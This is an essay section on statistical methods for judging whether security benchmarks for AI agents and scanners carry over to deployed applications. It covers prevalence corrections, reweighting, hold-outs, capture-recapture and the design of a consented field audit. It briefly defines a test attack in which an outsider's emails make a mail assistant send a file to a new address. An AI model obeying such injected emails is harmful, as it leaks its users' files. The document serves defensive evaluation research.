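The results of the two source code studies cannot be meaningfully combined, because doing so mixes repositories with at least one automatic report and individual attacks that worked. Adding their counts gives 297 findings in 40,106 repositories, or 0.7%, while averaging their percentages gives 43%. The larger study also dominates the sum only because its automatic search was wider.

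Servers, repositories, packages and advisories can't be added together to form one denominator either. A popular Python server might be in both repository collections, have two advisories, and run at 30 internet addresses. A pooled count would include it many times, while an assistant that a company built for its own staff would probably not appear.

Even a consistent count of repositories gives every project equal weight. One of the 106 vulnerabilities is in bytebot, an agent that operates a computer and has about 11,000 stars. An attacker could use the vulnerability to run commands with full administrator rights inside bytebot's container, the closed environment it runs in. In the 0.27% figure, bytebot counts as much as an abandoned weekend project. The share of users exposed to a vulnerable server could be much higher or lower than the share of vulnerable repositories, and stars are only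 a rough guide to how many people use a project.

Comparisons are safer when a single study applies the same test to each group. Padilla's figures for critical servers can show a change between two scans, provided the scanner worked equally well both times. The ClawHub data can show how much results depend on the choice of scanner. Estimating prevalence from either would also require correcting for the scanner's error rates, which neither study has measured against verified cases.

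## How can external validity be argued for or tested?

A researcher who argues that a benchmark result holds elsewhere has to state what the benchmark and the target population have in common, and testing that argument requires measuring the target population. Published papers often omit both the statement and the measurement.

### What benchmark and security papers do now

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures cover benchmarks of every kind, not just security, and they depend on the reviewers' judgement. For 46 articles that were reviewed twice, agreement averaged a kappa of 0.52.

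In *Chasing Shadows* (NDSS 2026), Evertz, Risse and colleagues checked 72 security research papers on language models, published at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, for nine pitfalls such as test data leaking into training. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that affected or probably affected them. In 34 papers (47%), researchers generalised from the models they tested to other models without checking, and only 5 of those papers discussed the problem. Fifty-three papers (74%) described the model too vaguely to identify the exact version, and none of them mentioned this.

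A pitfall doesn't prove that a result is wrong, and Evertz and colleagues accept that some pitfalls are hard to avoid. To see how much one of them could matter, they repeated a hate speech detection experiment from a paper that had named its model only as GPT-4. The detector caught 82% of hateful posts with one version of GPT-4 and 41% with another.

### Turning a threat into a test

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, distinguish threats, things that could go wrong when a result is applied elsewhere, from licensing assumptions, conditions that, if true, would justify applying it. They observe that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because explicit assumptions invite more criticism than threats do.

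A typical threat-to-validity statement is "our results may not generalise to other agents". No observation could count against this statement, because it would be reasonable whether the results carried over perfectly or not at all. A testable version would be "on the Python projects in this list, the scanner's recall for injection flaws is within 10 points of its benchmark recall". Someone could test this by drawing projects from the list and measuring the scanner's recall on them.

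Even without new data, a researcher can often calculate how much a threat to external validity could change a result. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned 31,132 agent skills from two online marketplaces and flagged 8,126, or 26.1%. They had excluded 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed, and they warn that malicious skills are probably more likely to disappear. If all the missing skills would otherwise have qualified for the study, the flagged share would lie between 21%, if the scanner flagged none of them, and 40%, if it flagged all of them. Flagged skills could therefore be considerably more common than reported, but they would not be rare in either case.

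### Reweighting by type of flaw

If a benchmark and a target population differ only in their mix of flaws, a researcher can correct for the difference. She calculates the tool's recall for each type of flaw, then averages the results using each type's share of the flaws in the target population:

$$\text{recall in target} = \sum_t \text{recall}_t \times \text{share}_t.$$

Here is an invented example with ten benchmark flaws:

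| Type of flaw | Found on the benchmark | Share of benchmark flaws | Share of target flaws | Contribution to recall in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | 5 of 5 | 50% | 15% | 15 points |
| Missing authorisation | 1 of 3 | 30% | 60% | 20 points |
| Risky configuration | 2 of 2 | 20% | 25% | 25 points |
| Total | 8 of 10 (80%) | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The tool's recall falls from 80% to an estimated 60% because the flaws it tends to miss are more common in the target population. But most of the weight in this estimate falls on three authorisation cases, of which the tool found one. If it had found two, the estimate would be 80% again. The 95% Wilson interval for one in three is 6% to 79%, and this uncertainty alone means that recall in the target population could be anywhere from 44% to 88%.

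Pearl and Bareinboim use the same arithmetic in an example from medicine. Researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can average the age-specific effects, weighted by New York's age distribution. The theory mainly concerns causal effects, such as how much an injected email raises the chance of a leak, but Pearl and Bareinboim note that it can also help to transfer statistical findings, such as recall, between observational studies.

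The calculation depends on assumptions that the researcher should state. One is that the tool finds the same proportion of each flaw type in the benchmark as in the target population. Another is that the weights reflect all the flaws in the target population, including those nobody has found. Published counts seldom cover all flaws. Sun and colleagues' counts, for instance, exclude missing authorisation by design, so using them as weights would give authorisation flaws a share of zero and raise the estimate in the example to 100%.

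Reweighting also requires the benchmark to contain every type of target flaw, because a type with no cases has no measured recall to weight. Suppose prompt injection makes up 20% of the target flaws and the benchmark has no cases of it. If the other types keep their relative proportions, they contribute 48 percentage points to overall recall. Prompt injection could add anywhere from 0 to 20 points, so overall recall is between 48% and 68%. Leaving out prompt injection and rescaling the other shares would give 60% again, but this assumes that the tool detects prompt injection exactly as well as it detects the other types on average.

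### When the type of flaw is a proxy

Reweighting by type of flaw also fails if type is only a proxy for what makes a flaw hard to find. Agent Audit found every injection and code-execution flaw in its own benchmark. In Langflow, however, it found none of the three vulnerabilities that AgentFuzz found, which were probably of the same type. Reweighting by type could not have predicted this, because benchmark recall for that type was 100%.

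Suppose a scanner finds every injection flaw that lies within one function and misses every flaw that spans several. If 90% of the injection flaws in a benchmark lie within one function, but only 30% of those in deployed applications do, the scanner's recall for injection is 90% on the benchmark and 30% in deployment. Reweighting the benchmark results by flaw type leaves the estimate at 90%, while reweighting by the number of functions each flaw spans corrects it to 30%.

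Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the same difficulty with an example in which language proficiency stands in for age. If two cities differ in proficiency only because people in one city learn the language earlier, the average effect of the treatment is the same in both, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. If the cities differ in age, the effect may differ too. If age isn't measured, the data look the same in both cases, so the researcher has to know why the populations differ.

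They represent this knowledge in a diagram of causes and effects, with a marker on each variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. Leaving a marker off means assuming that the mechanism is the same. If every variable has a marker, the researcher has to estimate the effect from scratch in the new population. For a scanner, the necessary knowledge includes how it follows data through code. For the mail assistant, it includes which model reads the email and whether the send tool asks for confirmation.

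### Correcting a scanner's count

A different correction starts with a scan of the target population. The share of applications that a scanner flags is not their prevalence of vulnerabilities, because the scanner misses some vulnerable applications and flags some sound ones. Let $F$ be the flagged share, $\pi$ the true prevalence, $r$ the recall, and $s$ the specificity, which is the share of sound applications that the scanner correctly leaves unflagged. Then

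$$F = r\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi).$$

Solving for the prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in this way and traces to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

$$\pi = \frac{F + s - 1}{r + s - 1}.$$

Suppose a scanner flags 30% of applications and has a specificity of 90%. If its recall is 95%, the estimated prevalence is 0.20/0.85, or 24%. If its recall is 40%, the estimate is 0.20/0.30, or 67%. A researcher who uses a benchmark's recall of 95% when recall in the field is 40% would report about a third of the true prevalence.

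The recall must also use the same unit as the flagged share. Benchmarks usually report the share of flaws found, whereas prevalence is the share of applications that are vulnerable. If every vulnerable application has three flaws and the scanner has an independent 40% chance of finding each, it flags 78% of the vulnerable applications. Using 78% as the recall gives a prevalence estimate of 29%, while using 40% gives 67%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions, acknowledges a mismatch like this in its correction and therefore presents the result only as an illustration.

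Even when the units match, small errors can have large effects on the corrected estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the scanner's recall must exceed its false-alarm rate, or its flags do not point to vulnerable applications. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, recall minus the false-alarm rate, is small. With a recall of 15% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the denominator is 0.05, so a one-point change in the flagged share moves the estimate by 20 points.

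When flaws are rare, a small error in a scanner's assumed specificity can badly distort the estimate of their prevalence. If 1% of applications are vulnerable, a scanner with 90% recall and 98% specificity flags about 2.9% of them. Assuming 99% specificity would give an estimated prevalence of 2.1%, and assuming 97% would give a negative number. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, avoids this problem by applying the correction only to reports that have passed an initial search. About 78% of those are true cases, whereas the rate among all reports is closer to one in a thousand.

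Researchers do apply error rates measured on one kind of data to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured how well an automatic judge recognised similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, using pairs that included comments from AI reviews. It then used the same error rates for pairs written entirely by humans, an assumption it called "plausible but untested". Applying a security scanner's benchmark error rates to other applications would be riskier, given Agent Audit's results outside its benchmark.

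### Measuring the error rates in the target population

Liu and colleagues took a better approach with their agent skills. Two security researchers labelled 200 skills from the same marketplaces without seeing the scanner's verdicts. They judged 63 vulnerable, of which the scanner found 52, a recall of 82.5%. The scanner correctly left 129 of the other 137 unflagged, a specificity of 94.2%. Correcting for these error rates changed the estimated prevalence only from 26.1% to 26.5%, because the missed skills and the false alarms nearly cancelled out.

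The published 95% interval is 23.1% to 30.2%, but applying the method that Liu and colleagues describe to their counts gives a wider interval, about 21% to 31%. The sample had equal numbers of skills from the two marketplaces, although one supplied 64% of all the skills. Weighting the sample to match those shares raises the recall slightly, to 83.8%.

The correction removes the scanner's errors relative to the human labels, but it doesn't change what the labels mean. Liu and colleagues count unpinned dependencies (software components whose versions can change without notice) and excessive permissions as vulnerabilities, along with malicious code. The 26.5% therefore estimates the share of skills that contain a pattern on their list. When they ran 25 of the most suspicious skills in isolation, 18 behaved maliciously, 4 were inconclusive and 3 were false alarms. Because those 25 were among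 the most suspicious, they can't show what share of all 8,126 flagged skills an attacker could exploit.

### Holding out projects and dates

A hold-out tests a tool on cases that its makers did not use to build it. The makers should hold out whole projects, because the tool finding a second flaw in a project they have already studied is little evidence of how it will perform on new software. A stricter version holds out a whole source of cases, as *When Benchmarks Lie* did with its datasets.

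Holding out test cases by date imitates how people use a tool, which is to look for flaws in software written after the tool's rules. Liu and colleagues did this on a small scale. They used 500 skills to decide which patterns to look for and another 300 to adjust the rules. They then froze the rules and collected the 200 test skills in the final week, so they couldn't fit the rules to the test cases. But all the skills came from a single month, so the test doesn't show how well the scanner would work after a year of new attacks.

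If a tool uses a language model, the cut-off must also come after the model's training data ends. Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of training on test cases by adding 20% of them to the training data of models that detect vulnerable code. This raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by about 0.08 to 0.11.

Hold-outs still include only flaws that somebody has found. If researchers disclose mainly simple command injections this year and next, a tool that finds only those will pass. New disclosures may also differ from old ones because people have fixed the easiest flaws or started using better tools. A failed hold-out is therefore good evidence that a benchmark score doesn't carry over, while a pass is weaker evidence that it does.

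### Matching planted flaws to organic ones

Experts can test whether planted flaws resemble organic ones by trying to tell them apart in a shuffled set with names and comments removed. If they do much better than chance, the planted flaws have some recognisable feature, which the benchmark's makers can try to identify. If they don't, the flaws look alike to experts but may still differ in how easily a tool finds them. The hand-planted faults that Andrews and colleagues studied were meant to be realistic but seemed harder to detect than real ones.

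A more useful test is to run the tool on matched pairs of flaws. The experts match each organic flaw to a planted one of the same type, with similar permissions and a similar number of steps between the attacker's input and the dangerous operation. Suppose there are 40 pairs, and the tool finds only the planted flaw in 12, only the organic one in 3, and both or neither in the other 25. If both kinds were equally easy to find, a split at least this uneven among the 15 pairs with differing results would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the planted flaws are probably easier to find, even after matching.

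The experts should choose the pairs before seeing any results, or they may match flaws on how easily the tool found them. They can match only organic flaws that someone has already discovered, so the comparison leaves out the undiscovered flaws that a new scanner is supposed to find.

### Estimating what nobody found

Capture-recapture offers an estimate of those hidden flaws. Suppose two teams examine the same application. One finds $a$ flaws, the other finds $b$, and $m$ flaws are on both lists. If every flaw is equally easy to find and the searches are independent, the second team should find the same share of the first team's flaws as of all flaws. The estimated total is then

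$$N = \frac{ab}{m}.$$

If the teams find 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25 different flaws, so an estimated 5 remain. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a way for a company to do this before releasing software. A code-review team records the vulnerabilities it finds but doesn't fix them, and the company then counts how many of them its testers also find.

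The estimate can be badly wrong even if the teams never communicate. Suppose an application has 20 easy flaws that each team has an 80% chance of finding, and 40 hard ones that each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 20 flaws and about 13 are on both lists, so the formula gives a total of about 30 instead of 60. The lists overlap this much because both teams find most of the easy flaws. The formula can also overestimate the total when two tools use different methods. If one reads code and the other sends hostile emails, for example, their lists may hardly overlap.

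*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that the method requires the number of flaws that both searches found. Nobody can therefore apply the formula to Lv and colleagues' published counts, which omit it. Both searches must also examine the same version of the program. *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2012) criticises earlier work for counting the vulnerabilities in every version of a program as if they belonged to one application.

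A deeper objection is that there may be no fixed total to estimate. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, uses the theory of computing to argue that undiscovered vulnerabilities may be practically unlimited. If so, 30 could only be an estimate of something narrower than all the flaws in an application, such as how many of the 828 dangerous calls that AgentFuzz examined an attacker can exploit. Prevalence also has to be defined narrowly, because if every application has some undiscovered flaw, the share with at least one flaw of any kind is 100%.

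### Testing whether benchmark rankings predict field rankings

A company choosing a scanner needs to know whether the one that does best on the benchmark will also do best on its own applications, but it may not need an accurate estimate of recall. To test whether the ranking holds on real applications, researchers would rank several tools on the benchmark, publish the ranking, and then run the same versions on a random sample of those applications.

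The test needs more than a few tools. Two unrelated rankings of three tools agree completely one time in six, but two rankings of six tools do so only once in 720. The test also needs more than a few applications, since Agent Audit beat AgentFuzz on Aider but lost to it on Langflow. And a correct ranking can hide a large drop in performance. Two tools with recalls of 95% and 60% on the benchmark might find 30% and 10% of the flaws in the field. The company would then choose the better tool but greatly overestimate how many flaws it finds.

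In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) estimated models' underlying capabilities from their scores on some benchmarks, then used those estimates to predict their scores on benchmarks that had been left out. The results don't show whether a score predicts what happens in deployed applications, because the predictions were tested only on other benchmarks.

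The thesis points out that some estimates of a specific capability mostly measured the language model's size, because larger models tend to do better on everything. A field test would have the same problem. If scanners with stronger language models do better both on a security benchmark and in the field, the two rankings will agree even if the benchmark's scenarios are poorly chosen. Researchers should therefore check whether the security benchmark predicts field results better than the model's size or its score on a general programming test does.

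### A study that connects the benchmark to the field

All these methods would be more informative if researchers applied them to one random sample of applications. Suppose a hosting company wants to know how many of its customers' mail assistants would leak a file to a stranger, and whether a scanner's benchmark score predicts how well the scanner finds those assistants. The target population is every mail assistant its customers are running on 1 March. The company's records provide the sampling frame, a list that Padilla did not have for MCP servers on the public internet.

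The study also needs a limited definition of the flaw. An assistant could count as vulnerable if an outsider can make it send a file to a new address within ten emails, using an agreed set of attacks that includes rewriting a message after each failure. The researchers would then take these steps:

1. They draw assistants at random from the company's list.
2. They copy each one into a test account with invented mail, and record its code version, model, permissions and settings.
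3. They run the scanner with the same version and settings as on the benchmark.
4. Auditors who don't know the scanner's verdicts read the code and try the agreed attacks, on both flagged and unflagged assistants.
5. In separate copies, the researchers plant the benchmark's flaws and run the scanner again.

Step 4 gives the prevalence, recall and specificity for this population. Step 5 shows why the recall differs from the benchmark's. If the scanner finds the planted flaws in the customers' code but misses the organic ones, the benchmark's flaws are too easy. If it misses both, the size or style of the surrounding code is a more likely explanation.

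The number of audits depends on the precision required. For a 95% interval of plus or minus $e$ around a share $p$, the usual formula is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{e^2}.$$

The required sample is largest when the share is 50%. In that case, a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires a sample of about 96 assistants, and a margin of 5 points requires 385. These numbers hold for a large population. If the company had only 640 mail assistants, 241 audits would be enough for the 5-point margin.

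A sample large enough to estimate prevalence may still be too small to estimate recall, which depends only on the vulnerable assistants. If 20% of 385 assistants are vulnerable, the researchers have 77 cases from which to estimate recall. With a recall of around 60%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. With 96 assistants, only about 19 would be vulnerable, and the margin would be 22 points.

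### Auditing unflagged applications too

Manual audits are slow. Liu and colleagues' reviewers needed 15 to 30 minutes for each skill, so one person would need 96 to 193 hours to audit 385 skills. Auditing an assistant with thousands of lines of code would take much longer.

Researchers can save work by scanning a larger random sample and auditing only part of it. Suppose they scan 1,000 assistants and the scanner flags 300. They audit a random 100 of the flagged assistants and find that 70 are vulnerable. They also audit a random 100 of the 700 unflagged assistants and find that 10 are vulnerable. Scaling up these rates gives 210 vulnerable assistants among the flagged and 70 among the unflagged, for a prevalence of 28%. The scanner's recall is 210/280, or 75%. The margin of error on the prevalence is about 5 points with 200 audits. A simple random sample would need about 290 audits to match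 it. Auditing only the flagged assistants would give neither the prevalence nor the recall.

The auditors will miss some flaws too. If two auditors examine the same assistants separately, their disagreements will show how much the result depends on the auditor. Both may still miss the same difficult flaw, so the study measures only the prevalence of flaws that a competent audit of a given length can find.

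### Consent, access and disclosure

Researchers can read open-source code without permission, but they need a customer's permission to attack its running assistant, and some customers will refuse. Suppose the company invites 385 customers, 231 agree, and 46 of those (20%) have vulnerable assistants. The prevalence in the whole sample could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 154 assistants are vulnerable, to 52%, if all of them are. The refusals create far more uncertainty than the planned margin of 5 points, and inviting more customers doesn't narrow this range if the same share refuses. The company could reduce refusals by including permission for security audits in its hosting contracts, or by offering to fix whatever the auditors find.

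Even with consent, researchers may not have access to everything an assistant depends on. They would have to replace a customer's private database, for example, with a mock-up that has different permissions. They should report such cases separately instead of counting them as safe. They should also copy the assistants as soon as they sample them, since some may go offline within days, as many of Padilla's servers seemed to.

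Once the auditors find a serious flaw, they can't ethically wait until the end of the study to tell the customer. But the customer will probably then fix it, which would change the result of any later test. With a saved copy of the application, the auditors can notify the customer immediately and continue testing the old version.

Vulnerability disclosure can delay publication of the evidence. Padilla gave developers 90 days before making vulnerabilities public, and 49 of the 68 advisories were still confidential when the paper appeared. A bridging study could publish its total counts right away and release the details as customers fix the flaws. Even the counts need care, because a table showing one vulnerable assistant at "a hospital in Geneva" might let an attacker identify it.
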